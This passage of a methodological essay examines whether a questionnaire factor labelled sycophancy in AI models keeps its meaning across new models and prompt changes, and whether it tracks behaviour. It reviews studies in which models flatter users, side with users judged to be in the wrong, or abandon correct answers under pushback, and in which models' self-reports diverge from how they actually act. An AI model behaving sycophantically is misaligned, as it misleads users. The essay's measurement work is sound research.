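For sycophancy, a spread-out loss is the more worrying kind. The nine surviving statements about sycophancy belong to four different factors, so an axis rotated towards them would run between the named factors, whose φ values don't measure how well that axis is matched. If the axis lay along the poorly matched direction, its φ would, under the same assumptions, fall to .59 when Kimi was removed from the pool, while the φ values of all five named factors still looked acceptable. An analyst can check this by rotating every refit to the sycophancy target and also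 reporting φ for that column.

Canonical correlations have the opposite weakness, because they count every direction equally, however little the items vary along it. Under the assumptions above, the five losses in φ should add up to at least 1 − ρ. For OpenAI they add up to .53, close to the expected .54. For Moonshot they add up to only .28, compared with an expected .41, so the direction that depends on Kimi is probably minor. It would be a mistake to read .591 as the loss of a major trait or to anchor a new trait in that direction.

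### The same 25 models, and newer ones

The φ values between halves of the runs were higher, but they provide little evidence about new models because both halves come from the same 25 models. With enough runs, φ would approach 1 even if the five factors were specific to these models.

A correlation near zero would typically differ by nearly .3 between two independent pools of this size, much more than between the two halves. The halves share the pool's sampling error, so comparing them cancels it out.

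Contreras notes that the stability of a model's scores between runs is not evidence about a new sample of models, but then relies on the φ between halves and the solution from averaged answers, which are not evidence about a new sample either. Contreras is more careful in the limitations section and does not claim there that the five factors are independent of this pool of models.

No one appears to have published a refit of the five factors on models released since mid-2026. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they fixed their list of models in mid-June 2026 and had the models answer as employees. They also tried an invariance check based on changes in CFI, but left it out of their scores because the confirmatory models did not converge reliably on the shorter subscales.

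Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should test invariance between language models as well as between models and people, since developers apply the same evaluations to all of them. They note that one public leaderboard listed more than 4,500 models. That many models would nominally solve the shortage of rows, but many are fine-tuned versions of a few base models and would not count as independent respondents.

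An easy first step would be to give the published 100 items to 25 newer models. That would be enough to compute φ and canonical correlations against the old solution, but not to test convincingly whether the loadings are equal. Suppose an item's sycophancy loading fell from .80 to .40 between two groups of 25 models, with an item variance of 1 in both. Even if researchers could observe sycophancy directly, the standard error of the difference would be about .22, and a test at the 5% level would miss the change more often than not. With 100 models in each group, the standard error would be .11, and the test would nearly always detect the change.

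## Does it keep its meaning when the prompts change?

A change of prompts is easier to study than a change of models, because the same models can answer both versions. Researchers can change the prompts in four ways: they can reword the same items, write new items for the same trait, change the response format (for example, from ratings to a choice between replies), or change the instruction about who is answering (for example, to "answer as a typical human"). *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) similarly separated a prompt into its instruction, items, language, option labels and option order.

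### A changed score and a changed loading

For one item and one factor, the model's answer is

x = ν + λf + e

where ν is the item's intercept. A new prompt can change the intercept, the models' positions f, or the loading λ, and only a changed loading means that the factor's meaning has moved. If the prompt adds half a point to every answer, the average rises but the items vary together exactly as before. If it makes some models more sycophantic and others less, the order of the models changes too, yet each item can still reflect sycophancy as strongly as it did.

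The reverse can also happen. In the six-item example, item 3 loads .60 on sycophancy and .30 on warmth. Suppose a new instruction swaps those two loadings, so that item 3 becomes mainly a warmth item. If the pool averages zero on both factors, item 3 keeps its average and its variance, so a study of scores would find no change. But its covariance with item 1 (pure sycophancy) falls from .48 to .24, and its covariance with item 4 (pure warmth) rises from .24 to .48.

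Studies of prompt sensitivity mostly report scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent prompts produced significantly different personality scores for the same model. The most relevant recent study, *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), is about sycophancy. It gave nine open-weight models the same situations under eight prompts. One prompt was neutral, and another asked for an independent judgement. The other six each added a line in which the user sounds certain, sounds unsure, asks for reassurance, is upset, says that others agree, or says that others disagree.

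The situations came from three datasets: requests for advice, forum posts in which other users had judged the author to be in the wrong, and statements containing an unsupported assumption. Agreeing with a statement or siding with a post's author counted as sycophantic. A judge based on GPT-4 decided whether responses to the advice requests were sycophantic, and it matched human annotators in 86.4% of the clear cases.

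The sensitivity score is the share of the 28 pairs of prompts that led to different labels for the same situation. If s of the eight answers are sycophantic, the score is s(8 − s)/28, which is 0 when all eight agree, .25 when one differs, and at most .57. Llama 3.2 3B scored .234 on the statements, close to the .25 that one differing answer per statement would give. Llama 3.1 8B scored .124 on the advice, and Qwen3 14B scored .118 on the posts.

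The table shows how much three of the added lines changed the share of sycophantic answers, in percentage points, on a subset of the items. The figures in brackets are averages for two paraphrases of each line.

| Added line | Statements | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22 (+20) | +15 (+14) |
| Says the user is upset | −1 (+1) | +5 (+6) |
| Asks for an independent judgement | −20 (−18) | −4 (−3) |

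A good measure of sycophancy should rise when the user asks for reassurance, because sycophancy is a tendency to give in to this kind of pressure. If every model's score rose by the same 22 points, the loadings would not change. But they could weaken if many models already sided with the user under the neutral prompt, because those models' scores would have little room to rise and the differences between models would shrink. Nine models are too few to check this with a factor analysis.

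### What each anchor needs

| What changes | Marker items | Target matrix | Loadings fixed at old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the same items | Work if the new wording is as pure | Works row by row | Work as a hypothesis to test |
| The items | Work only if the markers stay in | Needs new rows | Work only for items that stay in |
| Response format | Zeros carry over, the unit does not | Zeros carry over, sizes do not | Need rescaling at least |
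| Who is answering | Can be applied unchanged | Can be applied unchanged | Can be applied unchanged |

ESEM needs whatever its target needs.

A statement that has nothing to do with warmth should have a warmth loading of zero on both a five-point and a seven-point scale, because zero doesn't depend on the scale's units. Nonzero loadings do, and they grow by half if models simply stretch their answers from 1–5 to 1–7. Switching from ratings to a choice among ready-made replies is riskier, because the replies have a tone of their own. If the sycophantic reply is also the friendliest, choosing it reflects warmth as well, so its warmth loading is no longer zero.

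The last row of the table, where only the instruction changes, is probably the most dangerous case, even though it looks the most reassuring. The items and the scale stay the same, so any of the anchors can be applied without an error message. But a model told to answer as a typical human describes people rather than itself, so the factor may capture differences in how models see people. An analyst who fixes the loadings at their old values will still get a sycophancy score for every model, even if the factor no longer measures sycophancy.

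### Linking new items to old ones

Entirely new items have no old loadings, so something has to connect them to the old factor. One option is a linking set, a group of old items that the new pool of models answers alongside the new ones.

Let A be the unrotated loadings of the linking items in the new data, and B their loadings from the old study. The analyst solves AT = B for the matrix T, then applies the same T to the new items. With m factors, this requires at least m linking items, including m whose rows in B are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Five factors need five such items, whose 25 loadings provide the 25 restrictions needed for a unique solution. With more items, T becomes a least-squares solution, found by the same regression that begins Hurley and Cattell's method. Skipping their rescaling step lets the factor variances differ between the old and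 new pools. Comparing average levels also requires the linking items' intercepts to stay the same.

With only the minimum number of linking items, a change in one item's loading goes undetected. If item 1 is the only link for sycophancy and its true loading halves, the new items' sycophancy loadings appear doubled, just as they do when a scaling item changes between groups. Adding items 2 and 3 to the linking set would reveal the change, because no single T could then match all the old loadings.

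Linking items also have to stay in use for years, and published items can end up in training data. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* rephrased its items for this reason. A model trained on the old items but not the new ones may answer the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Researchers who study language models can also give the new items to the original respondents, which is rarely practical with people. They can do this as long as the developers still offer those models or have released their weights. With the old models' answers, the analyst can relate each new item directly to the old factor, without assuming that any linking item has kept its loading.

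### Direct and scenario items

Contreras already has data of this kind. The same 25 models also answered 60 scenario items that the factor analysis left out, five for each planned dimension. Each item described a user's request and offered four replies, graded by intensity but shown in shuffled order, and the model picked the one it would most likely give.

For matched dimensions, scores on the two kinds of item had an average correlation of −.067 across models. A model that scored as highly sycophantic on the statements was no more likely than any other to score that way on the scenarios. Chance alone doesn't explain so low a figure, because an average over 12 dimensions is considerably more precise than a single correlation among 25 models. Having only five scenario items lowers correlations, but not usually to zero. If the scenario scores had a reliability of only .30 and the statement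 scores .90, a true correlation of .60 would appear as about .31.

A habit of agreeing is not a good explanation either, because the balanced keying of the planned dimensions should nearly cancel it out of the direct scores. Contreras suggests that the two formats engage different response processes. That is plausible, but the items and the format changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

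It also compares only the models' rank order, so it doesn't test the loadings. The sycophancy statements had ended up on several factors, so their total score combines those factors, and the scenario total may combine them in different proportions. A more informative analysis would correlate each scenario item with the models' scores on the five factors. Contreras has released the data, so this would take almost no effort. About 15 of the 300 correlations should pass the 5% level by chance, so the analyst would have to look for a pattern across items.

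### Rewording, and changes without content

Song, Choi and colleagues come closest to testing whether structure stays the same when items are reworded, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). They rewrote all 84 items of a Big Five questionnaire and a values questionnaire to make the trait harder to recognise, but kept the response format and scoring direction. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

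They then measured how much of the variation in one model's item scores depends on the item's trait. For the Big Five, this share fell from .492 to .241 on average, and it fell in all eight models. Random grouping would give .093. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from .526 to .432, and it fell in only five of the eight models. Random grouping would give .231.

These shares show whether one model gives similar scores to items about the same trait, whereas a loading depends on whether models that score higher on one item also score higher on another. If every model rated itself 5 on all agreeableness items and 3 on everything else, the share would be high, but there would be no agreeableness factor. The rewording may also have changed the content. For example, someone who keeps talking when everyone else has finished sounds inconsiderate as well as talkative.

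Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, raised the share for the original values items from .417 to .613 on average in four pairs of models, while the share for the disguised items stayed at about .45. Song and colleagues conclude that tuned models respond more consistently when it is clear which value an item is about. The statement about expressing agreement "rather than voice my objection" is plainly about sycophancy, so an analyst choosing it as a marker should check that it still loads on the same factor in a less obvious wording.

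Changing the symbols that label the answer options, which carry no content, can move answers more than rewording the item does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open-weight models answer as five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), which gives 625 prompts per item and persona. On a Big Five questionnaire with a five-point scale, answers to two equivalent prompts differed on average by .50 points in the most consistent model and 1.05 in the least consistent. In most models, the instruction and the symbols affected answers more than the wording of the item or the persona did.

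The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may well be steadier. The pattern is still useful because it differed between families: Qwen models' answers changed most with the instruction, while Llama models' answers changed most with the symbols. In a table with one row per model, a new set of symbols could therefore raise some models' answers and leave others unchanged. If such a shift is in the same direction on every item, it acts like a response bias.

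### Who is answering

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* compared three ways of giving a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered as personas with a new conversation for each item, as personas with all items in one conversation, or without a persona after the researchers had filled in the first answer. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times in each setting. None of the nine loading tables showed the clean pattern found in people, where the items for each trait load together on their own component.

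With personas, the five-factor model fitted slightly better when all the items shared a conversation. For GPT-4, the CFI was .58 instead of .53, perhaps because the language model could use its earlier answers to stay consistent. But the study compared each setting only with people, not with the other settings. The three tables for one language model might all have differed from the human structure in the same way, in which case the structure would be stable across prompts but not human. The researchers did not test for equal loadings because the factor model did not fit any group well enough.

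Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models under three instructions. The neutral instruction didn't specify who was answering, the second asked for the answers of a typical human, and the third asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the human experience in question. Under the neutral instruction, one component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. It partly reflects how readily a model claims feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Under the third instruction, the largest component explained 41.3%.

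Two components of similar size need not be the same component. A more direct comparison used one set of item weights, derived from the neutral and typical-human answers, to score the models under both the neutral and the third instruction. The two rankings correlated .48. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is noise, since each model answered each item only once. For three items that happened to appear twice with identical prompts, the two sets of answers correlated just .55. Averages over many items are much more stable than single answers, so the instruction probably did reorder the models to some extent.

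When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. The items on which disagreement shrank most also tended to lose more of their loading on the questionnaire's main factor, with a rank correlation of −.215 over 1,292 items. Few studies of prompts offer evidence about loadings, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the team extracted the factors separately under each instruction, so a loading can fall because the factor's axis rotated.

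Part of the association may also come from the method. In 16 of the 45 questionnaires, which contain more than half of the items, too few models gave complete answers under the neutral instruction to allow a factor analysis. For these, Plisiecki and colleagues used principal components of the unstandardised answers, which give more weight to items that vary more. If an item's variance shrinks more than that of the other items, it loses weight even if its correlations with them stay the same. Comparing items only within the same questionnaire, as they did in one check, does not remove this effect.

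At least for the shorter questionnaires, an analyst could run a better test on the same data by checking metric invariance between two of the instructions. The analyst would have to let each item's specific part correlate across the two instructions, because the same models answered the same items twice. With 50 models, a fall in a standardised loading from .80 to .40 would be about two and a half standard errors at best, so the test could catch a change that large but would miss most smaller ones.

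## Does a factor named sycophancy track sycophantic behaviour?

Every anchor described so far ties a factor to questionnaire statements. A sycophancy factor could keep the same axis across new models and prompts and still be unrelated to whether a model gives in to its users. For the factor to track that behaviour, sycophancy must be one tendency, or a few that researchers can name separately, and models that describe themselves as sycophantic must also act that way.

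### Where the sycophancy statements went

The table shows, for each of the nine sycophancy statements that Contreras kept, which factor it joined and in which direction.

| Statement, shortened | Agreeing suggests | Factor | Agreeing moves the factor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids pointing out problems if the user is emotionally invested | More sycophancy | Responsiveness | Down |
| Expresses agreement instead of an objection | More | Responsiveness | Down |
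| Gives the same feedback whether the user wants praise or criticism | Less | Responsiveness | Down |
| Treats "that's not right" as information to evaluate | Less | Deference | Down |
| Gives balanced assessments to users who want reassurance | Less | Deference | Down |
| Re-examines the evidence when challenged | Less | Deference | Down |
| Softens criticism until the message is lost | More | Verbosity | Up |
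| Words disagreements so that they look smaller | More | Verbosity | Up |
| Cares more about being accurate than agreeable | Less | Guardedness | Up |

Responsiveness can't measure sycophancy, because its sycophantic and unsycophantic statements move the score in the same direction. Deference looks more promising because all three of its statements move the score in the right direction, but no model scored above 1.98 out of 5. The models therefore differ mainly in whether they agree or strongly agree with statements about good conduct. Contreras describes deference as related to sycophancy but broader, a tendency to treat the user's framing as authoritative whatever its content.

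Contreras had planned a separate dimension for sensitivity to criticism, but merged it into sycophancy because both covered giving way under pushback. The two statements about pushback loaded on the deference factor, while the two about softened criticism loaded on the verbosity factor. Giving way and softening criticism could be different tendencies. The split could also be an effect of keying, because the deference statements are all reverse-keyed for sycophancy and the verbosity statements are both forward-keyed.

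A six-factor solution didn't produce a sycophancy factor either. This is weak evidence against a general tendency towards sycophancy, because the data are only self-descriptions from 25 models. But it means this questionnaire currently provides no column of sycophancy loadings to use as a rotation target.

### One word for several behaviours

Researchers don't agree on what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers studied open agreement with a factual error, while only one covered subtle deference to the user's abilities. Of 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. For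 example, they generally recognised flattery as sycophantic, but not softened feedback.

These differences can reverse a ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT (Cheng, Yu and colleagues). *SycEval* challenged three older models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave way most often, at 62.47%, though ChatGPT-4o was only six points lower. ELEPHANT measured how far 11 models went to protect a user's self-image. A behavioural criterion can also be odd, since about three quarters of the changes that *SycEval* counted as sycophantic led to a correct answer.

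Evidence is mixed on whether models that show one form of sycophancy also tend to show others. *Syco-bench*, a benchmark by Tim Duffy, has four tests: siding with the user against a friend, mirroring the user's position, favouring ideas attributed to the user, and playing along with delusions. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger link in 15 models between giving in to one user and giving in to a group of other AI agents (R² = .31, a correlation of .56), and attributes this link to a shared susceptibility. With only 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about .06 to .83.

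Studies of models' internal activations suggest that different kinds of sycophancy have separate mechanisms. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) could strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement without affecting sycophantic praise, and vice versa. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) perfectly separated three proposed modes of sycophancy by their internal representations, whereas a classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time.

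None of this rules out a common factor, because two separate mechanisms can vary together across models if the same training strengthens both. Similarly, arm length and leg length are separate traits, but tall people tend to have longer arms and legs.

### A scale for observers

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, avoided self-report altogether. In three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers started with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier research, and kept eight. These form three factors:

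- Uncritical Agreement has three items: supporting the user's viewpoint, and (reverse-keyed) disagreeing with the user and questioning the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness also has three, about excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement has two, about enthusiasm for the conversation and for engaging with the user.

In the second study, ω_h was .70, meaning that a general factor accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores. It was .61 in the third study, which tested the structure on new participants and conversations. In that study, the three-factor confirmatory model had a CFI of .94, a TLI of .90 and an RMSEA of .11, and a one-factor model fitted significantly worse. Most of the three-factor model's misfit came from an extra link between the two reverse-keyed items. Allowing for this link improved the CFI to .97 and the RMSEA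 to .08. Rehani and colleagues attribute the link to the items' similar meaning. Since these are the only reverse-keyed items on the scale, the human raters' habit of agreeing with items could also produce it.

The general factor needs more cautious interpretation than the model's fit. In the second and third studies, the researchers told half of the chatbots to agree and flatter, and the other half to challenge the user. This manipulation makes agreement and flattery rise together whether or not they do so in ordinary models. If the two groups were about the same size, readers can use the published group differences to remove the manipulation's contribution.

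| Pair of facets | Second study: overall | Second study: within groups | Third study: overall | Third study: within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and Obsequiousness | .61 | .22 | .49 | .27 |
| Agreement and Excitement | .26 | .14 | .37 | .29 |
| Obsequiousness and Excitement | .32 | .23 | .32 | .23 |

Among chatbots given the same instructions, the facets are only weakly correlated. A large part of the general factor therefore comes from the researchers' instructions, so an ω_h of .70 shouldn't be generalized to models that were not told to flatter.

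Rehani and colleagues then had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 838 conversations. All three separated the two kinds of chatbot by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 and 1.6 for people. The researchers conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. On Excitement, though, people's ratings of the two kinds differed by only about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, while the models' ratings differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points. The models probably applied one overall judgement, "sycophantic", to every item. If so, factoring their ratings would give a strong general factor that came from the raters. Each model also rated each conversation only once, and the study didn't test whether the three agreed with one another.

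### One factor, three, or four

An analyst who wants to anchor "sycophancy" has to choose among three structures, which need different markers and different targets.

| What "sycophancy" names | Markers | Target matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One broad factor | Items from every facet, so that no facet dominates | All sycophancy items open in one column, with zeros on neighbours such as warmth |
| Three narrow factors | At least one pure item per facet | Each item open on its own facet, zero on the other two |
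| A general factor and three specific ones | Several items per facet | General column open for every item, zeros in the specific columns of other facets |

The broad factor is the easiest to report, but the choice of items also distorts it most easily. If an analyst adds five statements about praise, the factor shifts towards obsequiousness but keeps its name. A broad factor can also hide opposite relations between its components and an outcome. In both of the main studies by Rehani and colleagues, people trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −.26 and −.34) and excited ones more (.24 and .25), while the total score was almost unrelated to trust (−.08 and −.11).

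A model could include both a general factor and specific ones, but eight items are too few to estimate it well. Excitement has only two items, and their single covariance can't determine two specific loadings. Comparing fit doesn't normally help in choosing between a general factor above three facets and three correlated factors, because the general factor uses three loadings to reproduce three correlations and so normally fits exactly as well.

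The narrow factors look like the safer starting point for comparing AI models, because researchers can average them later but can't recover separate scores for agreement and flattery from a combined one.

### What models say and what they do

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported a gap between language models' self-reports and their behaviour. That gap might only mean that human traits describe language models badly, so Contreras tested for a similar gap using the five factors drawn from the models' own answers. Each of the 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every response except those from their own developer's models. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

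| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | .44 |

The reliability column comes from splitting each model's ratings into random halves and correlating the halves. Reliability limits how high the correlations in the first column could be. Even if self-reported deference matched true deference perfectly, it could correlate only about .55 with ratings this noisy. For guardedness, the maximum is .78.

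Noise alone can't explain the average correlation of .09, because people and judges agreed at .51 on the same models. But deference, the factor closest to sycophancy, could still have a moderate true correlation. Its 95% interval runs from −.54 to .23, and dividing the upper end by the ceiling of .55 gives .42. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

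Guardedness seems to be the clearest failure, since people rated it most reliably. But the correlation rose to .35 on the four prompts written to provoke caution, such as a request for a realistic scene about a fake driving licence. Most of the other prompts, including one about crocodiles and alligators, give a model little reason to be cautious, and four prompts are too few to settle the question.

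Verbosity is the one apparent success, but its correlation is fragile. The interval runs from −.18 to .70, and the estimate ranges from .20 to .47 when one developer is left out at a time. People also rated GPT-5.4 Nano, the outlier in self-reported verbosity, 1.77 standard deviations below average, and that one model probably accounts for more than half of the correlation. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

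On responsiveness, self-report correlated much more strongly with model judges' ratings than with people's ratings. The difference was just significant (p = .042) in a single test, without correction for the five factors. If one common factor explained all three measures, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. It was .18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that self-reports and judges' ratings may both reflect the same idea, learned in training, of how a helpful assistant sounds. If so, validating a sycophancy questionnaire against model judges could give an encouraging result even if the questionnaire measured nothing users would notice.

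Raters in this study did not rate sycophancy directly. For deference, they judged whether the AI "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment", which is not the same as endorsing something false. Several prompts are still well suited to provoking sycophancy. One user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, another has decided to leave college with one semester to go, and a third rejects a correct answer about the safety of MSG because of headaches after Chinese food. Contreras has released the responses, so researchers could rate them again with the items of the Social Sycophancy Scale and compare those ratings with the nine surviving statements.

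### Anchoring on behaviour

A more direct way to base the factor's name on observable behaviour is to include a behavioural score as a marker in the factor model. The score could be how often an AI model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

Using a behavioural marker wouldn't fix a questionnaire that is unrelated to conduct. If the marker loads .80 on the factor and a questionnaire statement correlates .09 with the marker, the statement can load only about .11. The analyst would have a well-named factor with almost no questionnaire items on it, which is at least informative.

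The analyst must also choose which behaviour to use, and *Syco-bench* suggests that this choice matters a great deal. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that most existing measures involve no human raters, although sycophancy implies seeking human approval. The SyPS experiments showed that scores also shift with the wording of the prompt, so a behavioural marker should average over several situations and phrasings.

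Instructing chatbots to be sycophantic provides another way to fix the factor's meaning. If an instruction shifts a model's factor positions by δ and changes nothing else, the model's average answers shift by Λδ, where Λ is the loading matrix. If δ lies entirely along the sycophancy factor, the shifts in the answers are proportional to the sycophancy column of Λ. The analyst can then use these shifts as a target for that column without judging what any item means.

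The method depends on an instruction that changes only sycophancy. If the instruction also raises warmth by half as much, the axis tilts by 26.6 degrees, the same error as using item 3 as the marker in the six-item example. The instruction used by Rehani and colleagues changed agreement and flattery together and raised excitement a little. A better design would vary agreement and flattery separately, telling some chatbots to agree without praising and others to praise while keeping their own judgement. The steering results of Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models can do this.

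If a model's prompt contains an instruction to flatter, the model can describe itself as a flatterer in self-reports simply by reading that instruction. Its answers would give the axis a sensible direction, but they wouldn't show that models without the instruction know how they behave.

### Agreeable characters and sycophantic ones

A sycophancy factor also has to be distinguishable from agreeableness, and *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* shows how hard that can be. The paper tested 13 small open-weight models (up to 20 billion parameters), each playing 275 characters. For each character, the model completed a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire and then responded to 4,950 opinions, typically followed by a question such as "Don't you agree?". A program classified the replies as agreement or disagreement by matching keywords.

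More agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic in nine of the 13 models. The correlation was .87 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a factor analysis of that model's characters would be unlikely to separate the two traits. GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite relation, at −.48, but its characters hardly differed in sycophancy (a standard deviation of .03 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Playing a character usually made a model less sycophantic. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy score of .36 without a persona and .05 on average with one. This is another reason not to interpret a persona factor as a trait of the model.

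An agreeable character may agree with the user because it shares the opinion, and the study did not record what each character would have said if the user had expressed no view. This makes the scores a weaker basis for anchoring. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines sycophancy more strictly, as shifting from a position the model has already taken. A marker based on such shifts would separate giving way from ordinary agreement.

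Sycophancy may not be most closely related to agreeableness in every kind of data. When people rated chatbots for Rehani and colleagues, sycophancy correlated .47 and .26 with perceived agreeableness, and .32 and .24 with perceived empathy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) reports preliminary work on four small models, in which the internal direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion. Enthusiastic wording in the sycophantic examples might explain that result, and Excitement on the Social Sycophancy Scale could overlap with extraversion in a similar way.

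Setting target loadings to zero can separate sycophancy only from traits that have items in the same analysis. A questionnaire meant to track sycophancy therefore also needs items about warmth and enthusiasm, preferably including some that a warm but candid model would endorse. The factors should be allowed to correlate. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, so forcing the two factors to be uncorrelated could hide a real relationship.
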